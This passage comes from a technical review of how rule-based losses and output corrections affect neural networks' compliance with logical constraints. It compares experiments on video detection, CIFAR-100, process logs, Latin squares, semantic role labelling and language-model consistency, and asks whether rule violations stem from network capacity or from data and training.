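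When six video-recognition networks were trained without the rules, more than 90 per cent of each network's predictions broke at least one rule at every score threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, and most broke about two. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, that there must be an agent and that it must have a location. Many of the violations may therefore come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones, although all six networks also predicted lights that were red and green at once.

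Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a rule loss modelled on SBR, with three t-norms and rule strengths of 1, 10 and 100. The loss usually improved detection, but it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. Too little capacity to satisfy the rules alone cannot explain this, because each rule concerns a single object and even a tiny network can satisfy such rules.

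Correcting the outputs removed every violation, which the rule loss alone did not do, and added about a millisecond per prediction. The correction never lowered the detection score when it favoured changing the labels that the network predicts least reliably, but it always did when it changed as few labels as possible. The best network scored 30.78 without rules, 31.78 with the rule loss, and 31.81 with both the loss and the correction, so nearly all of the gain in detection came from the loss.

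Li and colleagues measured how often networks broke a rule on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups. The rule required each group's probability to be 0 or 1, within a small tolerance, so a network had to put nearly all its probability on one group. They trained three image networks with 10,000 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled photographs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the rule held.

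| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 63.0 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| DL2 | 31.2 | 78.4 | 62.2 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 81.1 | 87.2 | 88.2 |

The DL2 rule loss raised rule satisfaction by 30 points in one network and halved it in another. Even the best method left the rule broken in at least 11 per cent of cases.

### Rules that conflict with the data

A rule can also be wrong for some cases, and then no network can both satisfy it and fit the labels, as in LTN's smokers example. Such rules are common when people extract them from records automatically. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* tests LTN on four such sets of records: hospital records of sepsis patients, two logs of loan applications and one of traffic fines. The task is to predict a case's outcome from its first events. The rules cover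 the order of events, the time between them and facts such as a patient's age.

The researchers first trained LTN in the usual way, with every formula in one satisfaction score. There are only two label formulas, one for each outcome, and they compete with all the rules. The two-stage version trains as follows:

1. For five epochs, the loss gives the label formulas a share of 0.8 and the rules a share of 0.2.
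2. Each rule then gets a score on held-out data, s̄ · exp(−λ · Var(s)), where s̄ is the rule's average satisfaction, Var(s) is how much the satisfaction varies between cases, and λ is 1 or 2. Rules that score below a threshold are dropped.
3. Training continues for 50 epochs with the labels and the remaining rules.

The table shows F1 scores for the version built on an LSTM, a type of network for sequences.

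| Event log | LSTM without logic | LTN, labels only | LTN, labels and all rules | Two-stage LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.59 | 69.10 | 18.79 | 75.82 |
| Loans 2012 | 52.44 | 53.18 | 45.00 | 57.25 |
| Loans 2017 | 69.47 | 69.71 | 66.27 | 70.67 |
| Traffic fines | 66.93 | 67.31 | 46.35 | 68.20 |

LTN did worse with all the rules than with none on every log, and far worse on the sepsis records. The researchers attribute this to vacuous satisfaction, the same failure as with the digit 6. With two stages, the rules helped on all four logs, though by only about a point on the two larger ones.

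The gain was greater on a second test set in which more cases obeyed the rules. Only 4 per cent of the sepsis training cases obeyed them, against 32.3 per cent of the test cases. F1 was 73.26 for the LSTM, 37.52 for LTN with all the rules and 89.96 for the two-stage version. The researchers chose additional test cases whose events and outcomes both agreed with the rules, which favours any method that uses the rules well.

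Pruning removes rules that conflict with the data, which it identifies by checking which rules the network breaks after learning mostly from the labels. It does not remove rules whose conditions are never true, because such a rule has an average satisfaction of 1 with no variation and so gets the highest possible pruning score. Only the larger share for the labels in the first stage can protect against these rules. The researchers did not test the weighting and the pruning separately, so their results do not show how much each contributes.

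## What do experiments that change the size of the network show?

If a network breaks a rule because its hypothesis space is too small, a larger network should help. A direct test would be to train several sizes of one architecture on the same inputs, labels and rules, with and without the rule loss, and plot the gain from the rule loss against size. Daniele and Serafini's argument implies little gain for the smallest networks and more once the hypothesis space contains a function that fits both the rules and the labels. The gain could then shrink again, because a large network with enough labels may learn to satisfy the rule without the rule loss.

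### The same rules at several network sizes

Ledaguenel and colleagues came closest to running this test. They compared plain training with three ways of using a rule. All three treat the outputs as independent probabilities instead of fuzzy truth degrees. The terrier example, with Dog at 0.8 and Animal at 0.3, shows how they differ.

| Combination | Probability | Probability given the rule |
|---|---|---|
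| Dog and animal | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Dog but not animal | 0.56 | 0 |
| Animal but not dog | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The rule forbids only "dog but not animal", so the probability that it holds is 0.44.

Semantic regularisation uses Semantic Loss, the rule loss from the previous section. It adds −λ log 0.44, or 0.82λ, to the loss on the labels, but a network with these scores still predicts "dog but not animal".

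Semantic conditioning removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as in the last column. It does this both during training and at prediction time, when it chooses the most probable remaining combination, here "dog and animal". The researchers propose semantic conditioning at inference, which applies only the prediction step to an ordinarily trained network.

Regularisation and conditioning pull the weights in opposite directions. For a label y that obeys the rule, the two losses are

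regularisation: −log P(y) − λ log P(rule)

conditioning: −log P(y) + log P(rule)

If the terrier's labels are "dog" and "animal", the loss is 1.43 without the rule, 2.25 with regularisation at λ = 1, and 0.61 with conditioning. Conditioning does not penalise a network for giving probability to forbidden combinations, because the prediction step discards them. Of the three techniques, only regularisation is meant to store the rule in the weights.

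The experiments cover three image tasks:

| Images | Labels | Rules | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | Exactly one digit is correct | Convolutional networks of several sizes |
| CIFAR-100 | 120: 100 classes and their 20 groups | Each class belongs to one group, and classes exclude each other, as do groups | DenseNets of several sizes |
| ImageNet sample | 271: 100 classes and the categories above them | Each class implies its parent categories, and categories with no class in common exclude each other | DenseNets of several sizes |

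Ledaguenel and colleagues trained networks of every size on the same images, for up to 100 epochs and with several random seeds. They measured exact accuracy, the share of images with every label right. All the true labels obey the rules, so any prediction that breaks a rule counts as an error.

The two techniques that apply the rule at prediction time were significantly more accurate than plain training and regularisation on all three tasks and across network sizes. Their predictions obey the rules at every size. The accuracy gains tended to shrink as the networks grew, but levelled off above zero. Conditioning during training helped most in the first epochs, and its advantage over conditioning at prediction time alone was smaller for larger networks.

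A shortage of capacity would make the gain grow with network size rather than shrink. However, the researchers describe the shrinking gain for the techniques together, so it does not show how the value of the rule loss changes with size. A rule loss also has little to add on this task. Like the driving rules, these rules need little capacity, and every training image has all its labels, so a network that fits the labels already obeys the rules on those images. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that rule losses particularly suit partly labelled data, a setting that Ledaguenel and colleagues left to future work.

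The design separates network size from the amount of data, but not from optimisation, since networks of different sizes may need different amounts of training. Part of the gain on the digits comes from conditioning on "exactly one digit", which is mathematically the same as replacing ten sigmoids with a softmax, which most digit classifiers already use.

### A fixed network on Latin squares

Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2021), in *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*, kept the hidden layers fixed and varied the problem and the data. The task was to complete a Latin square, an n × n grid in which every row and every column contains each number from 1 to n once. The network receives a partly filled grid and scores every pairing of a number and a cell as a possible next move. It has three hidden layers of 512 units for 7 × 7, 10 × 10 and 12 × 12 grids.

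The labels come from finished squares. A program removes the numbers in random order, and each removal gives one training example, with the removed number as the right move. The rule comes from a simple checker that forbids a move if the cell is already full or the number already appears in that row or column. The rule loss, which the researchers based loosely on SBR, is the squared difference between each of the network's scores and the checker's output, which is 1 for an allowed move and 0 for a forbidden one. The checker allows some moves that make the square impossible to finish, so the rule loss rewards some bad moves.

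Another version of the loss penalised only forbidden moves. It did no better than choosing moves at random, probably because the network could satisfy it by scoring every move low.

We can prove that all these networks have the capacity to reproduce the checker. A move is forbidden because of one of three kinds of fact: a row contains a number, a column contains a number, or a cell is full. There are n² facts of each kind, and one hidden unit can detect each by adding up n inputs. That takes 3n² units, which is 147, 300 and 432 for the three grid sizes, always fewer than 512. The next two layers can copy these sums unchanged. The score

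σ(10 − 20 × the three sums that concern the move)

is then 0.99995 for an allowed move and at most 0.00005 for a forbidden one. If a trained network breaks the rules, the cause is therefore not that it cannot represent them. It must also fit the labels, though, and on the 12 × 12 grid this construction leaves only 80 units per layer free for that.

Silvestri and colleagues used each trained network to fill 500 empty grids without the checker's help. Each number should appear exactly once in every row and column, which makes 2n² requirements per n × n grid. The table gives their counts of broken requirements as a percentage of the total.

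| Grid | Random numbers | 10,000 squares, no rule | 10,000 squares, rule loss | 100 squares, no rule | 100 squares, rule loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 59 | 20 | 7 | 41 | 8 |
| 10 × 10 | 61 | 27 | 8 | 53 | 7 |
| 12 × 12 | 61 | 38 | 18 | 51 | 13 |

The rule loss at least halved the violations in every row. With it, a network trained on 100 finished squares did about as well as one trained on 10,000, or better. Some of the remaining violations were unavoidable because the program fills the cells in a fixed order, so even a perfect copy of the checker would sometimes reach a cell where no number is allowed.

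Rule violations rose on the largest grid. Silvestri and colleagues attribute the weaker results on large grids to too little data, because the number of finished squares stayed the same while the number of possible grids grew enormously. But the hidden layers also stayed the same width while the network had to track more facts. The study did not vary that width, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

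A second measure was whether the network's top-ranked next move left a square that could still be completed. With 10,000 training squares, the rule loss helped on the 12 × 12 grid but hurt on the 7 × 7 grid, where the network learned to rely too heavily on the incomplete checker. With 100 training squares, the network without the rule loss did much worse. The network with it did about as well as choosing at random among the moves the checker allows, because the loss had mostly trained it to reproduce the checker.

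An earlier version of the study, from 2020, tested only the 10 × 10 grid and reached more optimistic conclusions. When the researchers cut the training set from about 730,000 examples to 50,000, the network with the rule loss lost little accuracy. They point out that a label concerns one move, whereas the rule loss covers many, which on that grid means a target for all 1,000 outputs per example. They also found that applying the checker at prediction time barely helped the trained networks, unlike in Ledaguenel and colleagues' experiments, probably because the networks had already learned to avoid the moves it forbids.

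### Random tensors inside LTN

The network behind an LTN predicate can also change while the rules stay the same. The 2016 form of LTN multiplies pairs of features together through a trained tensor with six layers. *Randomly Weighted, Untrained Neural Tensor Networks Achieve Greater Relational Expressiveness* (Hong and Pavlic, 2020) replaces that tensor with a fixed, random one of 200 layers, followed by a small trained network.

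| | Trained tensor | Random tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers, predicate about one object | 24,972 | 4,020 |
| Adjustable numbers, predicate about two objects | 99,084 | 4,020 |
| Fixed random numbers, predicate about one object | 0 | 832,000 |

Both systems learned from the same photographs and the same rules about which objects are parts of others, such as the rule that a whole object cannot be part of another. They had to name the objects and decide whether one was part of another. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, with 95 per cent confidence intervals from five runs.

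| Task | Objects | Trained tensor | Random tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | Indoor | 0.77 ± 0.027 | 0.77 ± 0.012 |
| Name the object | Vehicles | 0.73 ± 0.017 | 0.71 ± 0.030 |
| Name the object | Animals | 0.69 ± 0.028 | 0.69 ± 0.024 |
| Is one part of the other? | Indoor | 0.64 ± 0.060 | 0.66 ± 0.049 |
| Is one part of the other? | Vehicles | 0.53 ± 0.065 | 0.58 ± 0.037 |
| Is one part of the other? | Animals | 0.60 ± 0.092 | 0.64 ± 0.070 |

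Hong and Pavlic conclude that random tensors are better at detecting parts. The random tensors' average is higher for all three groups of objects, but the intervals overlap every time, so it is safer to say that the two versions perform about equally. The random version has only about a sixth as many trainable weights for one task and a twenty-fifth as many for the other. The number of trainable weights is therefore a poor guide to capacity, which also depends on what the fixed parts of the network compute.

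This comparison holds the data and rules constant, so only the form of the predicate and its training differ. But neither architecture can represent every function the other can, and having few trainable parameters may also make a predicate easier to train or less likely to overfit. The study has no version without rules and measures accuracy instead of rule violations, so it does not show whether either architecture uses the rules better.

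### Rule losses on a pretrained model

Researchers often fine-tune a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, which means they continue its training on a specific task. Such a model has many millions of weights, so it is much less likely to be too small for a simple rule.

Li, Palmer and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Tuning for Semantic Role Labeling*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Semantic role labelling means finding who did what to whom. In "Mary sold the car to Tom", the verb "sold" has a seller, a thing sold and a buyer. The researchers wrote three rules:

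- A verb has at most one phrase in each core role.
- A phrase that plays a role for one verb must lie entirely inside or entirely outside any phrase that plays a role for another.
- A verb takes only the core roles that a dictionary called PropBank lists for it.

They built the loss from the product residuum and the Gödel "and" and "or", and took logarithms. As in the staged training for SBR, the model learned from labels alone for 30 epochs, then from labels and rules for five more. The comparison model also had a second round of training, so extra training cannot explain the difference.

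The table shows the percentage of verbs with a duplicated core role and the F1 score for the roles, on test data from two collections of sentences.

| Training sentences | Model | Duplicates, no rules | Duplicates, rule loss | F1, no rules | F1, rule loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-05, 1,100 | RoBERTa | 13.35 | 7.46 | 72.65 | 73.36 |
| CoNLL-05, 36,000 | RoBERTa | 1.71 | 0.85 | 87.85 | 88.03 |
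| CoNLL-12, 2,700 | RoBERTa | 6.92 | 4.12 | 75.96 | 76.59 |
| CoNLL-12, 90,000 | RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.50 | 86.47 | 86.61 |
| CoNLL-12, 90,000 | BERT | 1.32 | 0.79 | 85.88 | 86.09 |

The rule loss removed 40 to 50 per cent of the duplicates in each row, but adding more labels removed many more. On CoNLL-05, training on the full set without rules produced less than a quarter as many duplicates as training on the small set with rules. The model was the same, so the violations with little data did not come from a lack of capacity. Li, Palmer and colleagues suspect that networks learn rules mostly by memorising examples, which would explain why how well they follow the rules on new sentences depends so much on the size of the training set.

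They repeated the test on BERT, an older and weaker model, to find out whether the small F1 gains on the largest collection were due to the data or to RoBERTa's strength. BERT's gain was similar, so they attribute the small gains to the amount of data. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design and differs mainly in its longer pretraining on more text, so this comparison varies pretraining more than network size.

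On held-out CoNLL-05 sentences, with the full training set, violations of the dictionary rule fell only from 3.23 to 2.99 per cent. The human labels break the rule in 2.34 per cent of cases. Increasing the rule strength lowered accuracy without reducing violations much. The model never receives the dictionary as input, so it can satisfy the rule only by memorising the entries for verbs in the training data. A larger model would not remove this limit, which is of the same kind as the missing citations in Citeseer.

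### Language models that contradict themselves

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, applied a rule loss to models that answer questions in plain language. They ask the model questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and treat the probability of "yes" as the probability that the statement is true. The loss is −log P(rule), as in semantic regularisation.

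One version of the rule includes the known truth of its condition. If people have recorded that an albatross is a bird, and the rule is that every bird is an animal, the only permitted combination is "bird and animal". With probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two statements, the loss is

−log(p₁p₂) = −log p₁ − log p₂

This is the ordinary loss for two labelled facts, one of which nobody had to label.

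Calanzone and colleagues first fine-tuned Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million weights, on different subsets of 1,072 facts about seven things, such as an albatross and a daffodil. The test data contained 12,636 facts about 85 other things. Consistency here is the share of rules whose conclusion the model accepts, counting only rules whose condition it accepts. Before fine-tuning, the model had a consistency of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.81 on the facts.

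| Facts used in training | Consistency, labels only | Consistency, rule loss | F1, labels only | F1, rule loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only facts that serve as conditions | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of the rule loss, because about 90 per cent of the facts are false and the model trained only on labels learned to answer "no" to nearly everything. The other rows show more clearly that this benefit shrinks as labels become plentiful and is gone at 75 per cent. The model stays the same throughout, so the experiment tests only the effect of the amount of data.

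Calanzone and colleagues then compared Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. The implication column covers rules whose conditions are known to be true. The negation column shows how often the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The last column averages these scores with three others.

| Model | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
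| 7 billion, not fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 70 billion, not fine-tuned | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion, labels only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7 billion, implication rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion, implication and negation rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The larger model, with ten times as many weights, was better at implications but worse at negation. The small model trained on both kinds of rule scored far higher than either untuned model, so the small network already had the capacity to be much more consistent before tuning but had not been trained for it. The effect of training can be narrow, since the model trained only on implication rules gave the same answer to a statement and its negation almost every time.

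Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. The untuned small model's average ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 depending on which pair of answer words the prompt asked for, such as "true" or "false". After training with both kinds of rule, the average stayed between 0.77 and 0.83. Fine-tuning also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, where lower is better, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 with the rules, though it rose to 116.9 with labels alone.

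The gains carried over less well to other kinds of facts. In a test on categories, the model learned rules about six broad groups, such as dogs and boats, and then answered questions about 432 narrower ones. Its F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and its implication consistency from 0.41 to 0.80. But consistency on the reversed rules, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog", fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

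Calanzone and colleagues also tested their models, without further training, on EntailmentBank, a set of science statements linked in chains of reasoning. The model trained only on implication rules was consistent on 98 per cent of the steps, but every statement in the set is true, so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100 per cent. This model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and never answered "no". The model trained on both kinds of rule sometimes answered "no". Its consistency was 0.69 on the shortest chains, lower than the untuned model's 0.87, and 0.68 on three-step chains, higher than the untuned model's 0.59. These results are weak evidence that consistency transfers to unfamiliar facts.

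*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, left the effect of model size to future work. The 2025 paper fine-tuned models with 0.77, 7 and 8 billion weights, but they come from different families and differ in pretraining as well as size. It did not fine-tune the 70-billion-weight model, so it does not show whether a larger model would gain more or less from the same rules.
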